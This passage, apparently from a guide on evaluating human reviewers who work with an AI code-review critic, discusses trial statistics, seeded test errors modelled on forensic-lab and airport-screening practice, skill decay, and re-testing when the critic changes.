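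Results also cluster by item, since some errors are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports a test of AI code review with planted defects, in which one setup found the defect in 18 of 24 attempts and another in nine. The difference looked significant (*p* = 0.019), but the 24 attempts were three runs on each of eight cases, and accounting for this raised the *p*-value to 0.109. Adding more reviewers for the same few errors leaves the same problem, so it is better to collect more errors.

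A team that can't spare 290 hours could drop one group or spread the trial over several months. It could also include more of the errors the critic misses, but then the reviewers, like the mammogram readers, would be working with a critic that performs worse than the real one.

### What to change after the trial

| Result for reviewers with the critique | What to try |
|---|---|
| They find more errors overall and as many of the critic's misses as people working alone | Show the critique from the start |
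| They find more errors overall but fewer of the critic's misses | Show the critique after a first pass, or withhold it from one of two reviewers |
| They find no more than the critic alone | Have them only filter its complaints, and spend the time saved searching for the kinds of error it misses |
| They reject many true complaints | Give better evidence, such as a failing test, and cut the nitpicks |
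| They accept many spurious complaints | Raise the threshold, or require a test that reproduces each flaw |
| They miss the same errors as people working alone | Add a different check, such as a security scanner or a specialist |

More than one row can apply, and the best choice may differ between risky changes and routine ones.

Reviewers may be searching less hard than before even if the result isn't statistically significant. For example, if each group made only 20 independent judgements and recall on errors the critic missed fell from 40% to 30%, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 40 percentage points to a rise of about 20.

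### Checks once the critic is in use

The critic and the reviewers will probably do worse in ordinary work than in a trial. In the worked example, half the changes contained errors. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the critic's warnings will be false. Ghafouri estimated that 63% of the best AI judge's warnings would be right if 5% of records were faulty, but only 25% would be right if 1% were faulty.

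People also find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which is one reason airports add pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that airports use these pictures to keep screeners in practice and to measure how many threats they detect.

Reviewers in a trial also know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as routine work than on announced tests. Hundl and colleagues' own laboratory, the Houston Forensic Science Center, therefore slips made-up cases into its normal work.

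A software team could test whether its reviewers catch errors that its critic is known to miss. It would plant such an error in a real change, run the critic, and, if the critic missed the error, send the change to a reviewer with the unedited critique. If the critic flagged the error, the change would test only whether the reviewer accepts a correct complaint. Someone outside the reviewing team should keep a list of the planted errors, and software should block every change that contains one from release, even if a reviewer approves it.

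People can learn to recognize planted test cases. Houston's analysts spotted 51 of the 901 completed test cases, including 31 of 284 drug cases. Sometimes the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for each correct guess and charges them a dollar for each wrong one. This helps it improve its fakes, but it has also made analysts more alert to them.

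Airport screeners rated 34% of a sample of the fake threats as unrealistic. They gave that rating to 65% of the threats among loose items in a tray, where a weapon might lie in plain view, and to 8% of those inside bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for signs of a fake instead of for weapons, and that screeners' scores on the fakes probably overstate how many real threats they would detect. The scores can still be useful for comparing screeners. In code, an author nobody knows or an error that doesn't fit the rest of the change might give away a fake.

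Reusing seeds makes this worse. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers recognize control questions that come from a small pool, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that annotators can collude to defeat them. The seeds can also be wrong. Every unexpected result in Houston came from a mistake in preparing the test. In one case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a cocaine sample because the people who made the sample had contaminated it. A team should therefore recheck the seed before blaming the reviewer.

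Houston aims for test cases to make up 5% of its work. A rule of thumb from crowdsourcing is to use the square root of the number of items each person labels, which for 400 reviews is 20 seeded test cases, also 5%. Twenty is too few to measure one reviewer's recall precisely. A reviewer who finds five of the 20 could have a true recall anywhere from about 10% to 50%, so the team should combine results from several reviewers before drawing conclusions. Hundl and colleagues think a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff for this kind of testing.

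The team can also withhold the critique on a small random share of real changes until the reviewer has saved a review. It then releases the critique, so it still gets every error the critic found. In the worked example, people working alone found 57% of the errors the critic flagged. If that figure drops to 40% a year later on similar work, reviewers have probably become less careful or less skilled. This check can't reveal errors that both the reviewer and the critic miss, so the team still needs seeds.

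Withholding critiques also gives reviewers practice in case the critic fails or becomes unavailable. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organization with a very good automated checker detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked. But its people's skills faded, and it detected only 21.5% when the checker first failed. With a weaker checker, it detected 86.8% before the failure and 75.0% after. These are simulated results, not measurements. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the rules for nuclear reactor operators to require a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests, and supervision for anyone who falls below the minimum.

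Ordinary review records can also contain warning signs. *Habituation at the Gate* found that reviewers approved more AI-written code as they gained experience. It recommends taking a second look at long runs of approvals by one person and rotating who reviews the AI's work.

When the critic's model, instructions or threshold changes, the team should run the new version on the saved test items. Reviewers are needed only to match its complaints to errors. The new critic may have the same recall but miss different errors, including kinds that reviewers have learned to leave to it. The team then needs new seeds, because the new critic may flag the old ones. If recall has risen or fallen much, the team should repeat the trial with people, since reviewers may search less when they have a better critic. The saved items also become outdated as the work changes, so the team should keep adding recent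 ones even if the critic stays the same.
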